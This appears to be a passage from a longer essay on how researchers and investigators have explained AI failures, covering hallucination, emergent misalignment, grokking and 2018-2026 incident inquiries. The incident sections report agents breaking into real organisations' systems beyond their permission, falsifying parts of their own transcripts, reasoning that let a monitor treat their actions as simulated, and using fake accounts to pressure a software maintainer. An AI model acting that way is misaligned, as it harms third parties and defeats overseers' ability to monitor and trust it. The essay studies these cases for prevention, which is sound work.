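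A language model's error rate on facts that follow no pattern depends on the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20 per cent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong after the first stage of training. The exact result subtracts (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* from this minimum, where *N* is the number of training examples. The minimum is then about 8 per cent with a million examples and about 19 per cent with a billion. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier version of the argument.

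Researchers can check this prediction by comparing rare facts with common ones, such as Einstein's birthday. The theory does not make hallucination inevitable, because a program that looked up a fixed set of answers and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate. The theory also predicts other errors less well. For example, Kalai and colleagues attribute miscounting the letters in a word to a poor model, after observing that a newer model spells the word out and counts correctly.

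Developers then train their models further, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues blame scoring for the errors that remain. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave credit only for correct answers, so a guess could gain points but never lose any. They propose telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. If *t* is 0.9, a mistake costs 9 points. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of being right is then worth

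0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points

on average, which is worse than the zero for "I don't know". This remedy follows directly from the explanation, but they supported it with arithmetic and a survey of tests, not by training a model under the new scoring.

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a mechanistic explanation of some false answers given by the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They traced a circuit, or group of connected features, that makes the model decline to answer by default. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this circuit. When the researchers switched those features on during a question about an invented person, Michael Batkin, the model answered that he played chess. They suggested that false answers can arise the same way without intervention when a name is familiar but the model has learned little else about the person.

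The experiment shows that this circuit can cause a false answer, but it doesn't measure how many ordinary false answers the circuit causes. The two explanations are compatible. Scoring that rewards guesses might train a model to suppress its refusals too easily, though neither study tested this.

### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported a failure they had discovered by accident after fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The fine-tuned model praised dictators, recommended crimes and gave other malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Secure code did not cause it, and neither did the same insecure code presented as teaching material. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates as 20 per cent of answers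 to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that emergent misalignment occurs because fine-tuning wears away a model's earlier safety training. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so loss of safety training cannot be the whole cause.

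The researchers looked for another cause with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into features, about 2.1 million in this case. They selected the thousand features that had become most active after harmful fine-tuning and adjusted them one at a time. The most influential feature was normally active on lines spoken by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Turning it up in the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models suppressed them.

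Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad answers strengthens features that make bad answers more likely, and a feature for villains affects answers on every subject. In cases they had not used to select it, this feature became more active when only 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, before the tests found any misalignment.

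Nadaf tested a similar idea on a smaller model by looking for the persona before any harmful fine-tuning. He compared the model's internal activity when the same text was attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one. Removing the resulting pattern throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the persona pattern to the model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

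But removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so there may have been no bad behaviour left to spread. Nadaf also failed to reproduce Betley's comparison. His model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time after training on insecure code, and 4.5 to 8 per cent of the time after training on the educational version.

In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. They fine-tuned a small model in three ways and then replaced the output of five heads with the output from the original model.

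| Fine-tuned on | Misaligned answers | With five selected heads restored | With five random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Risky financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Three of the five selected heads were the same in every version, which suggests a shared mechanism. But the test used only nine questions, and all three training datasets consisted of bad advice.

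Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found much less in common when they compared advice with code. They identified a direction of internal activity associated with misalignment in a model trained on insecure code. When they removed that direction from a model trained on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4.5 to 15.3 per cent, whereas removing the medical model's own direction reduced it to 1.3 per cent. This is good evidence against a single internal cause. A mixture of features fits the results better, and Wang and colleagues had already found that code and advice activated different mixtures.

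Li and colleagues think similarity to the training data explains the behaviour better than an evil persona does. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each of 822 questions was from its activity on the training examples. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the examples drew more harmful answers, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind. The figure comes from the best-performing layer of each model, so it probably overstates how well a layer chosen in advance would do. Distance also doesn't explain why the answers become malicious instead of just inaccurate.

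Other results complicate the persona explanation. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, found that some fine-tuned models gave harmful answers while describing themselves as aligned. *Position* (2026) reports misaligned answer rates of 4.5 and 5.9 per cent after fine-tuning on odd but harmless preferences, close to the 4 per cent another group had found with bad code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found wide variation across eight models and thirteen datasets, with no clear relation to model size.

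The simplest remedy was further fine-tuning, which did not require knowing the mechanism. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the misaligned GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a similar recovery in another model, but the good answers in their data were much longer than the bad ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared.

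Good test results can also be misleading. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) summarizes evidence from *Conditional misalignment* (2026), by Jan Dubiński and colleagues, that later training on harmless data can hide misalignment from general tests but leave it intact on prompts that resemble the harmful training. In one of their experiments, adding a special instruction during training cut misaligned answers from 11 to 2 per cent, but the rate rose to 13 per cent with some test prompts.

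### Grokking

Researchers have also explained surprising behaviour that was not a failure. In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues described small networks that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. With 97 numbers there are 9,409 possible sums, and the network was trained on some of them. It soon got all of those right but did little better than chance on the rest. Much later, its accuracy on the remaining sums suddenly rose to nearly 100 per cent, which Power's group called grokking. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), one would normally expect whatever helps a network fit its training examples to help with similar ones too.

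*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues, worked out from a network's weights how it adds numbers. The network represents numbers as points on a circle and adds them by rotation. Measurements showed this mechanism developing steadily well before test accuracy jumped, so the network had learned the method gradually.

Vikrant Varma and colleagues then explained why the network switches methods. Memorizing takes larger weights as the number of examples grows, while a general method needs weights of about the same size. Training that steadily shrinks the weights therefore favours the general method, but only if there are enough examples. They predicted that a network that had grokked would go back to memorizing if trained further on a small enough set, and that a set of intermediate size would produce only partial success. *Understanding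 AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that experiments confirmed both predictions.

*Why Do You Grok?* (2024) examines another theory, that the network first fits the examples with almost fixed internal features and learns better ones later. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) attributes the delay to a difference in size between the weights needed for memorizing and for generalizing. It correctly predicted no delay in another task, sparse parity, where that difference was missing.

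This work began with a surprising result that researchers could easily repeat, not with a failure. Varma's group predicted behaviour that nobody had reported, which is a harder test than most explanations of emergent misalignment have passed. But a small network doing sums is much easier to understand than GPT-4o, so the comparison does not show that harmless puzzles lead to better theories than failures do.

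## AI incidents and what their investigations have explained, 2018 to 2026

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system in use, testing or training causes harm or nearly does. Incidents are harder to study than grokking, which researchers can reproduce by retraining a small network as often as they like. An incident usually involves a larger system and a company with reasons to keep its records private. Investigators have been better at explaining why nobody prevented the harm than why the model behaved as it did.

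### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB could investigate the crash because it happened on a public road. Its final report, published in November 2019, used the car's data to reconstruct what the software had done.

The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but classified her at different moments as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It used an object's earlier positions to predict its path, but discarded those positions whenever the classification changed, so it could not predict her path across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

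The software determined that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before responding to an emergency, so that the car wouldn't brake hard for false alarms. At 40 miles an hour, a car travels about 59 feet in one second. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its software was driving.

The NTSB could find these faults because people had written the rules involved. It could also trace the effects of the changing classifications without having to explain why they changed. When Uber later simulated the crash with revised software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

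The NTSB named the probable cause as the test driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber, which had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, seldom checked whether drivers were paying attention, and had no safety manager for the programme. People who supervise a machine that usually works tend to stop watching it closely. A second person in the car might have prevented the death even with the same software.

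### Press reports and a company's own account

Most AI incidents get no investigation of this kind. The AI Incident Database, which the computer scientist Sean McGregor helped start in 2020, relies mainly on press reports. Its editors group the reports by event, and a developer can search the database to find out whether a similar product has already caused harm.

The database can't show how common a type of failure is, because nobody knows how many times people used similar systems without trouble, and journalists prefer dramatic cases. If the number of entries doubles, the cause may be more incidents or only more coverage. Press reports also rarely include a system's instructions or internal records. Marten's list of boiler explosions was incomplete too, but engineers had examined many of the boilers.

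A developer has much better records. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it three days later and soon published an explanation. Developers train such models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the weights to raise the score. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this had reduced the influence of the main score, which had kept flattery in check.

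OpenAI also explained why it had released the update. Its standard tests and a trial with users gave good results, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of its release tests specifically checked for flattery, and the company trusted the favourable results. It later said that it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a release.

OpenAI's account of the decision is good evidence, since the company knew which tests it had run. Its explanation of the flattery is plausible but weaker, because OpenAI presented it as an early assessment and did not publish an experiment that retrained the model without the new score.

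### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents (language models that carry out long tasks by using software) when the agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI did not realize that its own models were responsible until at least a week after the first problematic behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

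OpenAI invited three outsiders to study what the agents had done. Two worked for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and the third was a Redwood Research researcher under contract to METR. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they planned one two-day visit but ended up making three visits totaling six days. After the first visit, they had questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data. After the second, they pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI provided more.

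The investigators eventually had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. This was too much for three people to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they considered unreliable. A small part of the relevant activity was missing from the data. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts that the investigators checked, a problem that does not arise with flight recorders because an aircraft does not edit its own recording.

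OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 word-for-word extracts of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators said the report noted any other removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also admitted that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions.

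The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July. It excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to prevent similar incidents. The investigators could therefore describe what the agents did and the reasons the agents wrote down, but had little basis for explaining how training had led to this behavior.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported a test of one possible cause, reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by a method its developers did not intend. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, none of eight ordinary Claude models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to reward hack did so in 38 per cent of runs. As with emergent misalignment, training on one kind of bad behaviour had apparently led to another. The result shows that reward hacking can make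 such an attack more likely, but not that OpenAI's models had learned the behaviour in this way.

### Anthropic changes its diagnosis

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organizations. The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

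Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, in which a model does not reliably act as its developers intend. The models had often written that they were in a simulation, and the company mostly accepted that they believed this. On 9 September it revised its diagnosis and said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

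The revision came from experiments on the transcripts. In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Researchers showed each piece of evidence from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of the model, which judged that 79 per cent of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly recognized such evidence in only about 1 per cent of its steps.

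The researchers then reran the model from the point just before it committed to its plan. When they added evidence that the system was real, the model wrote that it might be real in about 88 per cent of runs, up from about 11 per cent, but it still went ahead in about 45 per cent, as before. It stopped publishing the package by the original route only when they stated plainly that the computer was on the public internet, and it then looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of runs.

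Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it had permission to attack. When given extra evidence that the company was real, the model still acted against it in 67 per cent of reruns, compared with 69 per cent without that evidence. A notice forbidding access reduced this to 23 per cent, and most of those cases involved only harmless reading. A direct instruction from the operator reduced it to zero. The same configuration mistake had therefore exposed different weaknesses in the two models, and Anthropic's original explanation did not fit either model well.

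Anthropic also found what it called a momentum effect. Mythos 5 stopped at once in 90 per cent of reruns when the transcript ended with a reminder to stay within the task, but in only 40 per cent when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic saw the same pattern in the other two incidents it studied closely.

The September report added a fourth incident, from January 2026, which the first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to end the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from stopping. It tried to stop seven more times and eventually broke into another organization's system. The combination of small faults that made this possible resembles the accidents Perrow described, but it does not explain why the model did not check whether it was allowed to attack.

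Correctly isolating the tests would have prevented all four incidents. Better monitoring might also have helped, but one of Anthropic's monitoring programs flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the program to treat everything as simulated. When the researchers gave the program only the actions and their results, it flagged about half of them.

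### Looking for a cause in training

Developers can use these findings to contain a model, but the findings do not explain where its tendency to dismiss evidence came from, and Anthropic found no single root cause. The company searched its training records for milder versions of the tendency, such as a model arguing that a forbidden shortcut was technically allowed. These appeared in 3.4 per cent of Mythos 5's training episodes early on and 2.0 per cent near the end, so training did not seem to be rewarding the tendency consistently.

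It did find a probable contributor. Anthropic had developed training exercises in which a task was impossible and the model earned a reward only for accepting this. It left them out of the final version of Mythos 5, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy. Researchers later took a copy of the model from midway through training and continued with a broader set of such exercises. They then compared the models in simulated situations, using another AI model to grade biased reasoning from 1 to 10:

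| Model | Average score for biased reasoning |
|---|---|
| Midway through training | 5.2 |
| Mythos 5 as released | 4.1 |
| Copy trained with more of the exercises | 2.8 |

Anthropic concluded that leaving out the exercises was a mistake and had probably made Mythos 5 worse. Its evidence is better than what OpenAI offered for GPT-4o, because it compares two ways of training the same model. But the copy may not have been trained on exactly the exercises Anthropic had left out, and the comparison does not show why Mythos 5 was so much worse than other models.

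Anthropic had chosen, run and interpreted these experiments itself. In September it announced that METR would conduct an independent investigation lasting at least eight weeks, with access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early November.

### The same model in another incident

An incident at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was a partial check on Anthropic's explanation. In late July AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, so Anthropic's configuration mistake could not have caused the incident. The model took unauthorized actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted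 malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code.

Both organizations published analyses on 23 October. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's reruns from one point in the transcript, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. Infobae reports that Mythos 5's rate fell to 13 per cent when researchers edited the model's notes beforehand to warn that it could harm real people. Once an attack was under way, though, the model stopped by itself in only 2 per cent of reruns, or 5 per cent with explicit evidence that the people were real. This fits the momentum effect Anthropic had described six weeks earlier.

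*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the incident for AISI by running the model in simulated copies of the test. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said this would harm real people. The study found similar results in models from other companies, which suggests that the problem does not come from one developer's training alone.

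The two analyses seem to conflict on whether warnings reduce attacks. AISI also edited the model's notes to identify the target as a real person unconnected with the test, but The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that this did not reduce the rate of attacks. The difference may come from how each team worded the notes or the point at which it restarted the model. Reruns after what looks like the same change can give very different results.

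AISI had already published its security and monitoring improvements separately. AISI (2026) explains that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected, so engineers can fix the containment before anyone understands the model's behaviour.

### Rerunning a model and testing a wreck

The Comet investigators could burst G-ALYU's cabin only once, but Anthropic could restart Mythos 5 from the same step many times and change a single sentence.

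A model restarted partway through a run already has its earlier actions in the transcript, and continuing them may be part of the problem. Starting from the beginning avoids this but requires a simulation of everything the model could reach. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 per cent of 150 simulated runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and 33 per cent. The newer models did this only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

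It is therefore hard to know whether newer models are safer or better at recognizing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this. Engineers who tested fuselages in water tanks did not have this problem, because a fuselage cannot recognize a test and change its behavior.

Models also change much faster than aircraft. The constants in Paris's law remain useful for as long as engineers use the same alloy, but within months Anthropic had two newer models to compare with Mythos 5. Anthropic gave the January incident less attention partly because it involved an early version of an older model, whose training had been considerably different.

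Outside investigators depend on what a developer lets them see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, used only Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto its publication. METR had better terms for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It saw other non-public data, and although Anthropic could redact the review, METR could disclose any redactions and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material. The AAIB relied on Boeing's test rig, but Boeing could not veto the AAIB's report.

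### Proposals for better inquiries

Carson Ezell, Xavier Roberts-Gaal and Alan Chan proposed in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) that investigators consider three kinds of cause: the system, including its training; the circumstances, such as malicious instructions hidden in a web page; and errors in the agent's reasoning, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documents about the system, access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used. Public reports usually leave out such records, so developers would have to keep them and provide them on request.

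After the Hugging Face incident, METR proposed that investigators establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. According to The Decoder, they would need to run the models involved, interview staff, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar behaviour. They might also remove part of the training data and retrain to see what changed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

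These inquiries can't begin if nobody reports the incident. OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had taken over a German-language wiki until Reuters made it public, as a Reuters story in The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude* recounts. In September 2026 the policy researcher Zaheed Kara made seven recommendations in GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. Most of them address problems that were visible in that summer's incidents:

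| Recommendation | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | California officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold |
| Include training, testing and internal use | The Hugging Face, Anthropic and AISI incidents all happened during tests |
| Require independent investigation of serious cases | OpenAI notified the European Union, whose rules do not require one |
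| Make it easier to identify whose agent was responsible | OpenAI took at least a week to recognize its own models |
| Specify which data developers must keep | METR's records of the Hugging Face incident had gaps |
| Test legal protection for early, candid reports | OpenAI did not disclose the wiki incident until Reuters did |
| Require and check repairs, and share the lessons | European rules do not require developers to share lessons routinely |

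Developers have some good reasons to withhold transcripts, which can contain private data, trade secrets or details that would help another attacker. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organizations that its models had broken into. These reasons justify limiting what investigators publish more than limiting what they see. American air accident investigators, for example, listen to cockpit recordings that the law forbids them to release.

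Legal protection could encourage companies to report incidents candidly, as it did with pilots who reported to NASA. It could also let a company avoid the consequences of recklessness by reporting it first. Regulators could protect only unintentional violations, as the FAA does, but they would have to decide what counts as unintentional when a company knowingly tests a dangerous model with weak containment.

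A more serious objection to reporting every near miss is the work it would take. In its wider search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, and a program selected 9.2 million of them for closer review by Claude. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as severe. A large developer can afford such a search, but a small one might not be able to. Regulators could not read millions of minor reports, so they would need a reporting threshold low enough to include a model that breaks out of a test without doing harm, but high enough to exclude one that merely tries a forbidden shortcut.

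Finding a cause in training costs even more, because the most direct test is to retrain a large model without the suspected cause. Anthropic reduced the cost by restarting training from a midpoint, but this can only test causes that act after that point.
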